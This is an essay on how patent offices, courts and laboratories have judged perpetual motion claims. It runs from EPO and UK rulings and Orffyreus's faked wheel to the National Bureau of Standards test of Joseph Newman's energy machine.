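The EPO has not always divided cases this way. In 1985 its examiners refused Joseph Newman's application because perpetual motion was not capable of industrial application. His machine later went to an American government laboratory for testing. The EPO's record of the decision on his appeal, *T 0005/86* (1988), lists only insufficient description. Christopher Wadlow, a legal scholar quoted in Just Patent Law (2020), wrote in 2007 that the decision seemed to discourage the more obvious objection and that he still could not understand why.

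In *T 1336/13* (2015), an EPO appeal board considered Georgios Lourgas's application for a "gravity engine", an elaborate version of the overbalanced wheel. Its weighted arms slid through an off-centre shaft inside an oval shell, so that one side of each arm was longer than the other. Lourgas agreed that the engine could not create energy and argued that gravity supplied it. The board replied that gravity is a force, not a form of energy, so an arm gains no energy over a full turn. It added that Lourgas had not explained how an oval path or extra arms could contribute any energy.

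The board concluded that the description was insufficient and that the invention was therefore not capable of industrial application. American examiners reason in the opposite direction, from lack of utility to lack of enablement, but both arguments start from the finding that the machine cannot work.

Another applicant claimed only a "rotor for magnetic motor", but the careful wording did not help. A rotor is the part that turns, and it is possible to make one. Just Patent Law's *T 1977/10* (2015) reports that the appeal board read the claim as covering a complete motor, defined a motor as a device that creates motion, and found that this one could not do so. The board cited Wikipedia for the conservation of energy.

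In an English court, Peter Crowley made much the same argument as Lourgas. IPKat's *Patentability*, a 2014 blog post, describes his machine as a conveyor belt hung with twelve bags, six on each side. Water filled the bags on one side, and their weight pulled them down and raised the empty ones. At the bottom, a roller squeezed the water into ducts that were supposed to carry it back to the top. Crowley accepted the first law of thermodynamics but thought gravity added energy from outside the machine. Mr Justice Mann held that the law applied to the machine and gravity together, and that losses from friction and turbulence would stop it. He dismissed the appeal as "totally without merit".

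IPKat jokingly asked why offices don't grant patents on machines that cannot work, since nobody could infringe a patent by building something impossible. Several readers answered seriously. One pointed to an American patent whose main claim lists a hub, spokes and sliding weights without mentioning energy. Such a claim might also cover a useful device, such as a gearbox for an ordinary engine, and the patent's owner could then sue the device's maker. Other readers worried that a patent would help promoters attract investors. This second risk is probably more serious, because many investors take a patent as a sign that a machine works, and few engineers want to build an overbalanced wheel.

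### The benefit of a substantial doubt

BlackLight Power's applications were much harder for the UK office to decide. The American company wanted patents for a plasma reactor and a laser that relied on the "hydrino", a form of hydrogen in which the electron orbits closer to the nucleus than standard physics allows. The inventor, Randell Mills, had developed a new theory of matter to explain the hydrino. The examiners objected that hydrinos contradicted accepted physical laws.

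The hearing officer, P. Marchant, decided that he could allow the applications only if the theory was more likely than not to be true. To meet that standard, the theory had to agree with accepted theories or improve on them, its predictions had to match experiments, and physicists had to accept it. The company supplied 116 papers. Marchant set aside those involving Mills, which left 37. Fifteen of these contained experiments, and most of the 15 had some connection with BlackLight or its predecessors. The experimenters had mostly measured more heat than they could explain, but they generally did not conclude that hydrinos were the cause.

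Marchant admitted that he could not assess the theory or the experiments as an expert would, so he gave most weight to whether physicists accepted the theory. He found that essentially none did and refused both applications.

BlackLight appealed to the Patents Court. It conceded that, on the evidence before Marchant, its theory was probably wrong, but argued that he had applied too strict a standard. Floyd (2008) agreed in *Blacklight Power Inc v The Comptroller-General of Patents* that the standard was too strict. He held that an examiner should first try to reach a conclusion on the balance of probabilities. If there is still a substantial doubt about a question of fact, the examiner should ask whether there is a reasonable prospect that a full trial with expert witnesses would come out in the applicant's favour. If so, the application should go ahead.

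The two standards give different results for theories that are unlikely but not absurd. Suppose an examiner thinks a theory has a 30 per cent chance of being right. The application fails under Marchant's test or the American preponderance standard, but it could succeed under Floyd's test if the 30 per cent reflects a real dispute that experts could settle at a trial. Floyd did not put a figure on a reasonable prospect, but he required credible evidence for it and ruled out "mere optimism".

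Floyd favoured the applicant because a court can revoke a patent that the office should not have granted, but nobody can later repair a wrongful refusal. Marchant had considered the same problem and worried more about the public, quoting an earlier decision that it would be "completely wrong" to give misleading applications the privileges of a patent. Floyd's argument is strongest when somebody has a reason to challenge a bad patent. If no competitor wants to build the machine, the patent may never reach a court, and investors could rely on it.

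The more generous standard does not help applicants who claim perpetual motion machines. Floyd explained that the UK office routinely refuses these claims after giving the applicant a chance to show that the machine obeys the laws of physics, or that it works. A promise to produce a working model later is not enough. *Section 4*, the chapter on industrial application in the UK office's manual for examiners, now states that a claim to a perpetual motion machine raises no substantial doubt, so examiners need not consider what might happen at trial.

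Floyd sent BlackLight's applications back to the office. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *BlackLight Power Inc* (2009) records that Marchant found no reasonable prospect that the theory would prove valid and refused the applications again. According to the manual, the criteria still included agreement with accepted theories, successful predictions and acceptance by scientists. The court had lowered the threshold, but Marchant was no better able to judge the physics. Floyd considered acceptance by other scientists a practical, if indirect, test for an officer in that position. But acceptance can come late, as it did for Gomberg.

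### Explanations and working models

An inventor does not have to know why an invention works. The Supreme Court held this in 1911, in a case about rubber tyres, and later courts have repeated it. A patent rewards someone for teaching the public to make and use an invention, and people can do both with a wrong theory of how it works, or with no theory. The Federal Circuit has told the Patent Office not to demand scientific explanations, because the Office "is not a guarantor of scientific theory".

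This rule helps the inventor of a device that works for unknown reasons, but it does little for the inventor of a perpetual motion machine. Once an examiner cites the conservation of energy, the applicant can reply by identifying an overlooked source of energy, as Lourgas tried to do, or by demonstrating a working machine.

Examiners cannot easily test a machine themselves. Stephen Kunin, a former USPTO official, explained that the Office has no laboratories or independent experts and often has to accept the test results applicants submit. This is a serious limitation for most inventions, but it matters less for perpetual motion machines because examiners already have strong evidence from physics that such machines will fail.

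Patent applicants once had to submit a model when they filed, a requirement Seymore traces to the Patent Act of 1836. Congress made models discretionary in 1870, and the current statute still allows the Office to ask for one. The USPTO's *Models, Exhibits, Specimens*, section 608.03 of the examiners' manual, states that the Office does not ordinarily require a model to prove that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion". When an examiner doubts any other kind of invention, the applicant can choose how to prove that it works.

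A USPTO guide for inventors, reproduced in USPTO.report's *models exhibits and specimens*, says the Office "may" ask for a model of a perpetual motion machine, so the exception does not require one from every applicant. The request is sensible because only an applicant who had such a machine, and not just drawings of it, could bring it in.

The USPTO still examines these applications, but its manual lets examiners shorten the comparison with earlier inventions, which is unlikely to affect the result. BlueIron's *How should examiners handle perpetual motion applications?* quotes its instruction that examiners should cite the best earlier inventions readily available and explain their relevance, without comparing them with each claim in detail.

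Seymore suggests the exception for perpetual motion probably came from Newman's dispute with the Office, which began with an application in 1979. He cites only the 2010 edition of the manual, so this is a guess. It would be wrong if an edition from before 1979 contained the same exception.

An examiner who only watches an inventor run a machine can confirm that it moves, but cannot tell whether it has a hidden source of power. The Patent Office therefore needs someone who can test the model. In Newman's case, it turned to the National Bureau of Standards.

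## Demonstrations staged by the inventor

A demonstration in front of witnesses is weaker evidence than it seems. William Kenrick believed he had discovered perpetual motion, but he admitted in *A Lecture on the Perpetual Motion* (1771) that an hour's run could not show that a machine would go for a year. Witnesses must also rule out every ordinary source of power before they accept the claim, and a dishonest inventor can fool them by hiding just one.

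Competent observers can miss a hidden power source. Gould (1928), in *The Wheel of Orffyreus*, recalled a sham perpetual motion wheel that ran on concealed clockwork. A watch repairer took it apart, cleaned it and put it back together without discovering the trick.

### The wheels of Orffyreus

Orffyreus, whose covered wheel convinced 's Gravesande, was born Johann Bessler around 1680. He worked as a healer and a watchmaker before exhibiting a 3-foot wheel at Gera, in central Germany, in 1712. He then built larger wheels, also covered, at Draschwitz and Merseburg. The Merseburg wheel was 6 feet across and could lift a 70-pound box of stones. In December 1715 a committee of eminent men certified it as a true perpetual motion machine. Gould points out that the lifting tests on these early wheels lasted only about a minute, and that much of the power probably came from the wheel's momentum.

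In 1716 the mining engineer Johann Borlach published an engraving of how Orffyreus's wheel might have been faked. In it, a servant in the next room pulls a rope tied to a rocking beam, which turns the wheel's axle through a crank. Orffyreus reprinted the picture to mock it, but Jenkins notes that his version added handles to the axle and obscured the crank. Christian Wagner, a Leipzig mathematician, said he could match the Merseburg wheel with a copper machine that he openly called a trick. Another pamphleteer offered Orffyreus 1,000 thalers to show that his wheel could run for a month or raise 70 pounds, as he had claimed.

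Leibniz had dismissed perpetual motion by gravity as absurd, yet he visited Orffyreus in 1714 and two years later recommended the wheel to the Russian tsar's physician as a valuable invention. Jenkins suspects that Leibniz, who had fallen out of favour with his own employer, hoped to please the tsar. Leibniz also advised testing the wheel for several weeks under strict surveillance, to produce a testimonial that would persuade a ruler to buy the secret.

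### The sealed room at Kassel

Karl, the Landgrave (ruling prince) of Hesse-Kassel, collected clocks and steam engines. He made Orffyreus a councillor and gave him rooms in Weissenstein castle, where Orffyreus built his largest wheel. It was 12 feet across and about 14 inches thick. Waxed linen covered it, and only Karl ever saw inside.

In October 1717 Orffyreus was told to move the wheel to a room where visitors could walk all the way around it. On 12 November Karl watched it turn and had the doors and windows sealed. His officials opened the room two weeks later, found the wheel still turning, and sealed it in for another 39 days. It was turning when they returned on 4 January 1718, and Karl issued a certificate that ruled out any suspicion of fraud.

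The test was long enough to exclude a store of energy inside the wheel. A later writer proposed that Orffyreus had hidden clockwork in the axle, since some clocks run for a year on one winding. Gould replied that one such clock ran for 403 days on an 81-pound weight falling 4½ feet. That is about 365 foot-pounds of energy, which is enough because a clock does almost no work. The Kassel wheel turned 26 times a minute. If friction took only one foot-pound per turn, that energy would have run the wheel for 14 minutes, and a one-ton weight falling the full 12 feet would have run it for about 17 hours.

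However, the seals only kept people out of the room. A cord or rod could still have carried power to the axle through one of the posts that held it up. Nobody watched the wheel while the room was sealed, either. Pomeroy, in *The Impossible History of Perpetual Motion*, asks why Orffyreus did not let observers watch through a small hole. This would have forced any hidden helpers to keep the wheel turning day and night for 53 days. Without the hole, they could have turned it only when the court was about to come in. The Landgrave could have tested for a hidden drive more directly by mounting the wheel on his own posts.

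In 1721 the architect Joseph Emmanuel Fischer von Erlach spent two hours experimenting on the wheel. He suspected that it was only coasting, so he stopped it with both hands and restarted it very gently. Within about two turns it was back at 26 turns a minute. He wrote to Desaguliers in London that this persuaded him more than watching it run for a year would have. A coasting wheel cannot speed up, so something must have been driving it, but his experiment could not show whether the driving force came from inside the wheel or from outside the room.

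's Gravesande made a similar test and found that the wheel stopped if he turned it only slightly but sped up if he pushed it harder. This should have troubled him, because a wheel that is always heavier on one side ought to start by itself. A wheel that needs a push, and then runs in whichever direction the visitor pushes it, behaves much as it would if a hidden helper were waiting to see which way to crank.

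Fischer also relayed an offer under which a London company would deposit £20,000 with the Landgrave or someone else, and Orffyreus would then reveal the mechanism. He would keep the money if the motion proved perpetual; otherwise the company would get it back. Schaffer (1995), in *The show that never ends*, notes that the news reached Newton in August 1721, while Parliament was still clearing up after the South Sea Bubble, a stock-market crash that had ruined many investors. Gould doubts that Desaguliers acted on the offer.

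's Gravesande examined the bearings of Orffyreus's wheel and found no connection with the adjoining room. Although his report favoured Orffyreus, Orffyreus smashed the wheel the day after the examination and wrote on the wall that the professor's impertinent curiosity was to blame.

### The maid's evidence

Orffyreus was said to be building a new wheel in 1727, but no record shows that he ever exhibited it. Later that year his maid, Anne Rosine Mauersberger, ran away and revealed that she, Orffyreus, his wife and his brother had taken turns cranking the wheels from an adjacent room. Kalka (2025), in *About Orffyreus' gift I have been keeping*, adds that the cranking often lasted whole days, that the pay was two pennies an hour, and that Orffyreus reportedly threatened to shoot her if she talked. She had a copy of the oath of silence he had made her swear. His wife had already told a government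 official about the deception and had been angrily ordered to keep quiet.

's Gravesande rejected the maid's story, saying that it contradicted what he had seen of the bearings and that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines". His first reason deserved some weight, although Jenkins points out that an axle can turn freely in open bearings and still connect to a mechanism inside the post. His second reason was poor, because Mauersberger was describing work she had done with her own hands, which she could do accurately without understanding mechanics.

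Her account was vague about the mechanism but, like Borlach's engraving, included a hollow post. Jenkins thinks nobody can now be certain how the wheels turned. Jean Allamand, 's Gravesande's editor, suggested that Orffyreus had tricked her into believing she was turning the wheel. Gould, who was inclined to believe in the wheel, objected that installing a secret drive in the prince's castle would have been difficult and very risky, but Orffyreus lived there under the prince's protection, which would have made the installation easier.

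### Desaguliers's reply

In *Remarks on Some Attempts Made towards a Perpetual Motion*, which he read to the Royal Society on 9 November 1721, Desaguliers complained that people were wasting time and money trying to imitate the Kassel wheel. He could attack its principle without seeing the mechanism because Orffyreus had said that weights drove it. Most imitators assumed that a weight becomes easier to lift if it travels up a shorter path, closer to the centre of the wheel. Desaguliers replied that the weight's vertical rise matters, not the length of its path.

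Desaguliers described an experiment with a lever whose two equal arms met at an angle of 120 degrees. One arm was horizontal and the other sloped downwards. A 4-pound weight hanging from the lower arm balanced 2 pounds on the horizontal one, so a 1-pound weight hanging from the lower arm would need only half a pound to balance it. He then rested a 1-pound weight on the end of the lower arm, against an upright board that made it rise straight up instead of swinging outwards. This kept the weight closer to the centre, as the inventors wanted, but it now took 2 pounds to balance it, because the board made it rise four times as fast for the same movement of the lever.

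This argument covers every wheel driven by weights alone, including wheels nobody has built, which no demonstration could have done. But nobody could learn from it what was turning the wheel at Kassel, and believers could still say, as 's Gravesande did, that Orffyreus had found some other force. Fifty years later Kenrick was still complaining that mathematicians had refuted particular schemes and not perpetual motion itself.

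### How two engineers' eyes and ears caught Redheffer

Charles Redheffer exhibited a machine in Philadelphia in 1812 and charged admission. Weighted cars on sloping tracks appeared to drive a shaft through a set of gears. He also sought public money. According to Live Science's *Perpetual Motion Machines*, the state sent inspectors on 21 January 1813 before paying him anything. They found the room locked and the key missing, and had to look through a window.

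The view through the window was enough to expose the machine. American Heritage's 1961 article *Why Won't They Work?* credits the discovery to Coleman Sellers, the young son of one of the inspectors. When one gear drives another, the teeth press together on one side, and that side wears down. Sellers saw that the teeth had worn on the wrong side. The shaft was driving the machine, so the power had to come from beyond the shaft.

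His father hired a local engineer, Isaiah Lukens, to build a similar machine with a spring hidden in an ornamental post, and invited Redheffer to see it. In American Heritage's account, Redheffer believed it was real perpetual motion and tried to buy out young Sellers by offering him a large share of the profits. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *A working replica of Redheffer's perpetual motion machine built by Isaiah Lukens*, he instead realized that the inspectors knew his secret and hurried out of the city. In either version, the copy showed that a hidden spring could produce everything Redheffer's visitors had seen, so their observations could not prove his claim.

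Later in 1813 the same kind of machine appeared in New York, where the steamboat builder Robert Fulton went to see it. He could tell from the sound that its speed was uneven, and he recognized the rhythm of a hand crank, which a person pushes harder at some points in each turn than at others. He offered to pay for any damage if he was wrong, then knocked away some thin strips of wood between the machine and the wall. The strips hid a loop of catgut, which he followed upstairs to an old man turning a crank.

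Kalka observes that a perpetual motion machine always seems to need an adjoining room where someone like Orffyreus's maid is at work. Some companies have since hidden human workers behind products they sold as AI.

### Keely's compressed air

John Keely, a Philadelphia mechanic, used a hidden tank in his demonstrations. From the 1870s until his death in 1898, he claimed to be developing a motor that drew on a force in the "ether", and he raised large sums from investors. *The Keely Motor Deception*, an 1875 attack from Scientific American, named a professor, a civil engineer and a practical mechanic who had vouched for him. In 1888 a court jailed him for contempt because he would not explain the machine to a committee of experts, according to an old newspaper notice in Kook Science's *John Worrell Keely*.

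Keely's demonstrations gave visitors a sense of control. He asked what pressure or speed they would like, stood at a small window between two rooms, and played a violin, zither or harmonica until the machine reached it. Scientific American's *Investigations at the Keely Laboratory*, from February 1899, reports that investigators who tore up the floors after his death found a hollow steel sphere under a trapdoor in a back room. It was 40 inches across and weighed 6,625 pounds. A solid steel ball of that size would weigh about 9,500 pounds, so the sphere's walls must have been around six inches thick, suitable for holding air at very high pressure. Thick-walled tubes ran under the floor and through a brick wall to the exhibition rooms. Holes beneath the oilcloth suggested that Keely had worked a valve with his foot.

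The visitors had chosen the settings but had never chosen the building where the demonstrations took place. A former employee said that Keely always made the final pipe connections himself, so even his own workers did not know how the system fitted together. NEH's *The Etheric Force Machine* notes that some supporters, mostly investors, kept defending him after the discovery.

### Steorn's jury

Steorn, a small Dublin company, claimed in 2006 to have a magnetic device, later called Orbo, that produced more energy than it used. It would not publish the details, but it recruited a jury of 22 scientists and engineers to judge the claim. A public demonstration in 2007 failed, and Gizmodo's *Independent Jury Rules on Steorn's Free Energy Machine* reports that the company blamed heat from the camera lights.

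The jury began work in February 2007 under Ian MacDonald, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Alberta. In June 2009 it announced its unanimous verdict that Steorn's attempts "have not shown the production of energy", and disbanded. The verdict went against Steorn even though the company had chosen the jurors and supplied the evidence. The wording helps to explain this, since the jurors only had to decide whether Steorn had shown what it claimed, not find a trick or prove the device impossible.

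In Ahlstrom's *Irish 'energy for nothing' gizmo fails jury vetting*, Steorn's chief executive, Seán McCarthy, disputes the jury's verdict and promises to license the technology before the end of the year. The company also said it had solved the main technical problems during 2009, which implied that the jury had judged an outdated version. An agreement at the start to test one identified device by a fixed date would have made that reply much weaker. NZ Skeptics' *The Calm after the Steorn* (2024) points out that Steorn had by then been taking investors' money for years.

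### Faults and controls

The same weaknesses recur across these cases, and each has a practical remedy.

| Fault | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor controls access | Redheffer's locked room | The examiner chooses the place and time, and may open the machine |
| The run is too short | The one-minute lifts at Gera and Merseburg | A run under load that outlasts any possible store of energy |
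| The power source is hidden | Keely's tubes | Moving the machine to the examiner's own stand and measuring everything that goes in |
| The observers know the wrong subject | The professor and architect at Kassel | Adding people who build such machines and people who know how to fake them |
| The inventor wants payment before disclosure | Orffyreus's £20,000 | A deposit with a neutral party, released after an agreed test |

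To rule out stored energy, a machine must run for longer than E/P, where E is the most energy it could hold and P is the power it delivers. A 100-kilogram machine made entirely of good lithium batteries, at about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, would hold 25,000 watt-hours and could deliver 100 watts for 250 hours, or about ten and a half days. A two-week run at that power would rule out batteries, but not a wire under the floor. The machine must also do measured work throughout, because an idling device, like Gould's clock, can run for a year on a small store of energy.

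Choosing the right experts is harder. Jenkins notes that scientists do not normally learn to look for deliberate deception. Practical skill helped Sellers and Fulton, but John Rowley, a well-known English instrument maker, saw the Kassel wheel and insisted for years that it was genuine. An examiner also needs permission to act on a suspicion. Fulton could break the woodwork because he had promised to pay for it. 's Gravesande could only look at the bearings, and the inventor destroyed the wheel afterwards.

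An honest inventor also has reason to fear theft, so secrecy does not prove fraud. The deposit Fischer described would have protected both sides, but his letter named no judge and specified no test for whether the motion was perpetual. The Landgrave could not have been a neutral judge, because he had already certified the wheel.

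## Tests by independent laboratories and expert panels

Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, came much closer than Orffyreus to facing a neutral judge and a specified test. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, spent three months measuring the power going into and out of his "energy machine". The Bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its test plan before it began. Newman still disputed the result, and his objections show what a claimant and a tester need to settle in advance.

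### Newman's machine

The machine looked much like an ordinary electric motor, apart from the size of its coil. A heavy magnet turned inside or beside a coil of copper wire, and a pack of dry batteries supplied the current. A commutator, a rotating switch on the magnet's axle, kept reversing the current so that the magnet went on turning. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Newman v. Quigg* (1988) describes versions with magnets of 90 to 500 pounds and coils of 500 to 9,200 pounds, with one coil reportedly containing 55 miles of wire.

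In August 1980, Newman filed the patent application that later reached the courts. A year after filing, he retitled it "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". In his theory, matter consists of spinning "gyroscopic particles", and the extra energy came from the machine releasing some of them, which turned a little of its mass into energy in accordance with Einstein's E = mc². Nobody could have checked this by weighing the machine, because a surplus of one watt would use up only about a third of a microgram of matter in a year. But testers could check for a surplus, whether or not the theory was right, by comparing the power going in with the power coming out.

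The examiner rejected Newman's application in 1981 and again in 1982. He also refused Newman's invitation to see the machine, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *In re Newman* (1985). The Patent Office's board of appeals agreed with the examiner that the claimed result was impossible. It accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor from Newman's drawings, but held that no motor could be more than 100 percent efficient, because such a motor could run forever on part of its own output. Newman demonstrated a model at the board's hearing, but the board's decision does not mention the demonstration, according to the same court's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989).

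### A former commissioner finds for Newman

Newman sued the Patent Office in January 1983. The two sides contradicted each other on technical questions, so Judge Jackson appointed a special master, an outsider who examines evidence and reports to the court. He chose William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents. In September 1984 Schuyler recommended that Newman receive a patent for his perpetual motion machine.

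Newman had given Schuyler several reports of tests, some from universities, in which the machine appeared to produce more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. *In Re Newman* (Kramer, 1988) adds that a NASA physicist, Lawrence Wharton, had volunteered to help the Patent Office and then became convinced that the machine's efficiency was well above 100 percent. The opposing evidence included a sworn statement from a Bureau employee, J. Rabinow, that Newman's result was "impossible". Schuyler agreed that nothing supported Newman's theory, but he called the evidence for a working prototype "overwhelming" and found "no contradictory factual evidence".

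Schuyler preferred measurements of the machine to the opinion of somebody who had not measured it. But he mistakenly treated the conservation of energy as only an opinion. The measurements behind that law made it far more likely that someone had misread a meter than that the machine worked. However, Schuyler could not use the law to identify which meter was wrong, and the Patent Office had no readings of its own to compare with Newman's.

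Some of Newman's evidence was very rough. Roger Hastings, a physicist who became his main expert witness, wrote in a 1984 affidavit that Newman had connected a 75-watt fluorescent tube across the coil. Hastings judged that the tube lit to "perhaps 10%" of full brightness, and from this he inferred an output of several watts from an input of a fraction of a watt. Few people can tell by eye how many watts a glowing tube is using.

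Judge Jackson decided that some of Schuyler's findings were clearly wrong and sent the application to a second examiner. The examiner rejected it in November 1984, objected that only people with an interest in the machine had tested it, and told Newman to send working models to the Bureau. Newman refused, and in October 1985 the judge ordered him to hand over a machine for testing.

### The terms of the test

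The Patent Office had already drafted terms that heavily favoured itself, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit listed in *In re Newman* (1986). Newman would hand over his models for at least seven months, before anyone had designed the tests. Only the Patent Office would know in advance what the tests were and who would carry them out. Newman and his lawyer could watch, but they could not bring an expert. The Bureau could take the machine apart or destroy it after reasonable notice.

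Judge Jackson cut the seven months to 30 days and let Newman bring one more observer to any final tests. But he also allowed the Bureau to disable the machine, and his order left out the requirement to warn Newman first. Newman appealed. In January 1986 the appeal judges agreed that the Bureau should test the machine, but ruled that it could not dismantle or destroy it without Newman's consent. Kramer explains that the Patent Office had said the Bureau would take the machine apart only after finding that it worked. The Bureau would then have been trying to learn why it worked, which an inventor does not have to explain.

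This restriction mattered very little in Newman's case, though it looks unwise after Redheffer and Keely, whose tricks were discovered only when someone broke the woodwork or tore up the floor. A hidden battery could have made a useless machine pass by increasing its output, but it could not have made a working one fail, so the Bureau would have needed to look inside only if the machine had passed.

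The judges also worried about the Bureau's neutrality. Kramer reports that a spokesman had criticized the machine to the press before the Bureau tested it, and that another employee had criticized it in an affidavit without having seen it. Scepticism was reasonable given what the machine was supposed to do, but announcing it in public was a mistake because it gave Newman a reason to distrust whatever the Bureau found. The Bureau then had more need to choose measurements that would give the same answer whoever took them.

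### What the Bureau measured

The machine reached the Bureau on 24 January 1986 without a power source. Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, asked Newman's lawyer how to operate it and where the energy came out. The lawyer sent four pages of Newman's self-published book, including Hastings's account of the fluorescent tube. Hebner concluded from these pages that he should measure the output across the coil.

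Newman came to the laboratory on 10 February with 116 nine-volt batteries. He adjusted the machine, connected the batteries, grounded it to a wall outlet and started it by turning the magnet by hand. Hebner then asked him where he wanted the output measured. Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer, and the party left.

On 20 March the Bureau published its test protocol. Under this plan, the team would connect resistors to the coil's terminals and measure the power the resistors received. The protocol's circuit diagram showed the connection to ground. Newman did not object to any of this or suggest another method.

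According to *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse, 1986), the machine's commutator connected and disconnected the batteries 24 times in each turn, so the current came in sharp pulses. The peaks could be about ten times the waveform's root mean square, the kind of average that determines heating. Many instruments misread a current like this, which could account for some of the earlier results in Newman's favour.

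Power at any instant is voltage multiplied by current. The team measured the input power with two wattmeters of different designs, each of which multiplied the two quantities as they changed and averaged the results. For the output, they measured the voltage across a resistor and calculated V²/R, where V is the root-mean-square voltage and R is the resistance. They did this in three ways. Because the battery voltage stayed almost constant, they could also check the input by multiplying that voltage by the average current. In one run, 806 volts and an average of about 5.2 thousandths of an amp gave 4.2 watts, and the wattmeter showed 3.9.

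The district court counted 77 measurements, with efficiencies from 27 to 77 percent. The highest figures came from a method that always overstated the output. After correcting for this, Hebner and colleagues reported efficiencies from 27 to 67 percent.

| Resistance connected to the coil (ohms) | Corrected efficiency (percent) | Power lost in the machine (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 29–30 | 2.3–2.5 |
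| 200,000 | 27–42 | 2.2–3.9 |
| 150,000 | 32–38 | 3.0–3.7 |
| 100,000 | 45–50 | 2.3–3.1 |
| about 50,000 | 40–67 | 2.3–4.9 |

Efficiency generally rose as the resistance fell, but the power lost, shown in the last column, did not fall with it. In one run at 400,000 ohms, about 3.5 watts went in, 1 watt came out and 2.5 were lost. In one at 50,000 ohms, 6.3 watts went in, 3.7 came out and 2.6 were lost. The resistor received more power because the batteries supplied more. The team stopped at about 50,000 ohms because the machine shook harder at lower resistances and they did not want to damage it. For efficiency to pass 100 percent at still lower resistances, the loss would have had to fall below zero, and it never fell below 2.2 watts.

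The uncertainty in the corrected efficiencies was 4 to 6 percentage points, far too small to raise 67 percent to 100. The team also gave the machine some advantages. They replaced the commutator's insulating tape often, because the commutator worked best with fresh tape. A filter on the input side made the measured input up to 3 percent too low, which slightly raised the calculated efficiency.

### Newman's objections

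At the trial in December 1986, Newman's lawyer argued that the Bureau had tested the machine incorrectly. It had connected the machine to ground, although Newman's diagrams showed no ground. It had filtered out the machine's radio-frequency current, which might be recharging the batteries, and had not measured how long the batteries lasted. Newman neither testified nor attended. He had insisted on having observers at the Bureau's tests, but nobody came on his behalf in three months.

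The objection about grounding was the weakest. Newman had grounded the machine himself in February, and the published diagram had shown the same arrangement.

Hastings testified that most of the machine's extra output lay in "back spikes", bursts of radio-frequency current at millions of cycles per second. He had picked them up on a transistor radio and used them to heat a beaker of water. Hebner's team attributed the spikes to sparks at the commutator and filtered them out because they interfered with the readings. The judge wrote that the team had not tried to measure them, but the Bureau's report contains a partial measurement. With a filter that passed only frequencies above 8,000 cycles per second, the team found at most 0.11 watts of input power, compared with nearly 4 watts at lower frequencies. The smallest loss they recorded was twenty times that 0.11 watts.

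This makes it unlikely that the spikes held the missing energy but doesn't rule it out, because the team had checked part of their equipment only up to 5,000 cycles per second. Hastings could have strengthened his case by measuring how much a known quantity of water warmed up and using that to calculate the energy in the spikes, much as Joule did with his paddles. The judge found that Newman's witnesses gave mostly qualitative accounts.

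All three witnesses said they had seen Newman's machine revive batteries. They had watched ordinary motors run a set of batteries down, and then watched Newman's machine run on the same batteries for hours. Afterward the batteries could drive the ordinary motors again, on two occasions for longer than the first time. Some of this is normal, because a dry battery recovers a little when it rests, and one too weak to drive a large motor can still supply a small current for a long time. A new nine-volt alkaline battery holds roughly half an amp-hour, so it could supply 5 thousandths of an amp to any machine for about 100 hours.

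The Bureau confirmed that, overall, power flowed out of the batteries. But it did not time how long the batteries lasted, so its results cannot fully explain what the witnesses saw. A fair test would have been to connect one set of run-down batteries to Newman's machine, leave an identical set to rest, and then measure how much energy remained in each.

Judge Jackson answered that the Bureau had no reason to run a battery test. Newman's application did not expressly claim that the machine recharged batteries. It mentioned current returning to the battery only twice, both times as destructive. Hastings did not connect the spikes with longer battery life until the trial. Newman could have asked for a battery test when he saw the protocol in March.

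### The judgments

In February 1988 Judge Jackson ruled for the Patent Office. He accepted the Bureau's results in full and found that the machine lacked utility and that the application did not adequately describe it. He wrote that, at best, the evidence showed the machine might run on dry batteries for longer than other machines, which may not have been comparable, but Newman had not applied for a patent on longer battery operation.

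The judge also inferred from Newman's behaviour that he had known the test would go against him. His behaviour was weaker evidence than the measurements, because an honest inventor might refuse to cooperate with a laboratory that had already criticized his machine in the press. Newman also told the appeal court that he had offered the machine for testing while the Patent Office was examining his application. But distrust does not explain why he would not say where the energy came out, since the answer could only have helped him if the machine worked.

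The appeal court upheld the judgment in July 1989. Hastings had a doctorate and had seen the machine run, and Rabinow had a government laboratory's reputation behind him, but after years in court their opinions had not resolved anything. The judge could assess the wattmeter readings without choosing between the two experts' theories.

The protocol would have been more useful if Newman had agreed to it. The Bureau published its plan, but Newman said nothing about it beforehand, so he could later say that the Bureau had measured the wrong thing. Before a test starts, claimants should have to state in writing what the machine produces, where to measure it and what result would count as failure. They should also have to raise any objections to the plan then or give them up. Judge Jackson in effect applied this last rule after the test. The Bureau at least avoided the problem that Steorn's jury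 faced, because it tested one identified machine that Newman himself had set up.

Hebner's team described its report as results on a single device. In the foreword, the Bureau's director, Ernest Ambler, went further and wrote that he could think of no way to build any device that broke the laws of thermodynamics. He was probably right, but 77 measurements of one machine could not have justified his confidence, which came from physics.

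The test was expensive, and no patent office could afford one like it for every unlikely invention. The district court ordered Newman to pay $103,015.48 towards it, but a bankruptcy court released him from the debt, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Joseph W. Newman v. Donald J. Quigg* (1990). The appeal judges did not decide whether the amount was reasonable.

### Two reports on a waterproof paint

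Physicists could have predicted the result of Newman's test. The Bureau had a harder job testing ordinary products, because nobody could tell from the laws of nature whether they would work. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, describes the trouble that followed from two such products.

In 1942 Leandro Tomarkin asked the Bureau to test Aquella, a waterproofing paint. He said he had no financial interest in it. That summer the Bureau painted four walls and tested them for leaks. In December it rated two walls "excellent" and two "good", but did not warn that such tests normally ran for several years. By the following June, three of the walls were "good" and one was "poor".

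Tomarkin had a copy of the first report but probably never received the second. He later appeared before a New York City board on behalf of the paint's manufacturer. In 1944 the board published the first report in full and approved the paint, although the Bureau had marked the report confidential and not for use in advertising.

Two national magazines then praised Aquella and misstated the Bureau's findings. The Bureau's director, Edward Condon, wrote a letter correcting them, and more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint received copies. After Georgia's governor supported people who wanted to sell Aquella, the secretary of commerce withdrew Condon's letter. Nobody had questioned the Bureau's measurements, but it had made the mistake of giving an early result to someone who could benefit from it, without saying in the report that the result might change.

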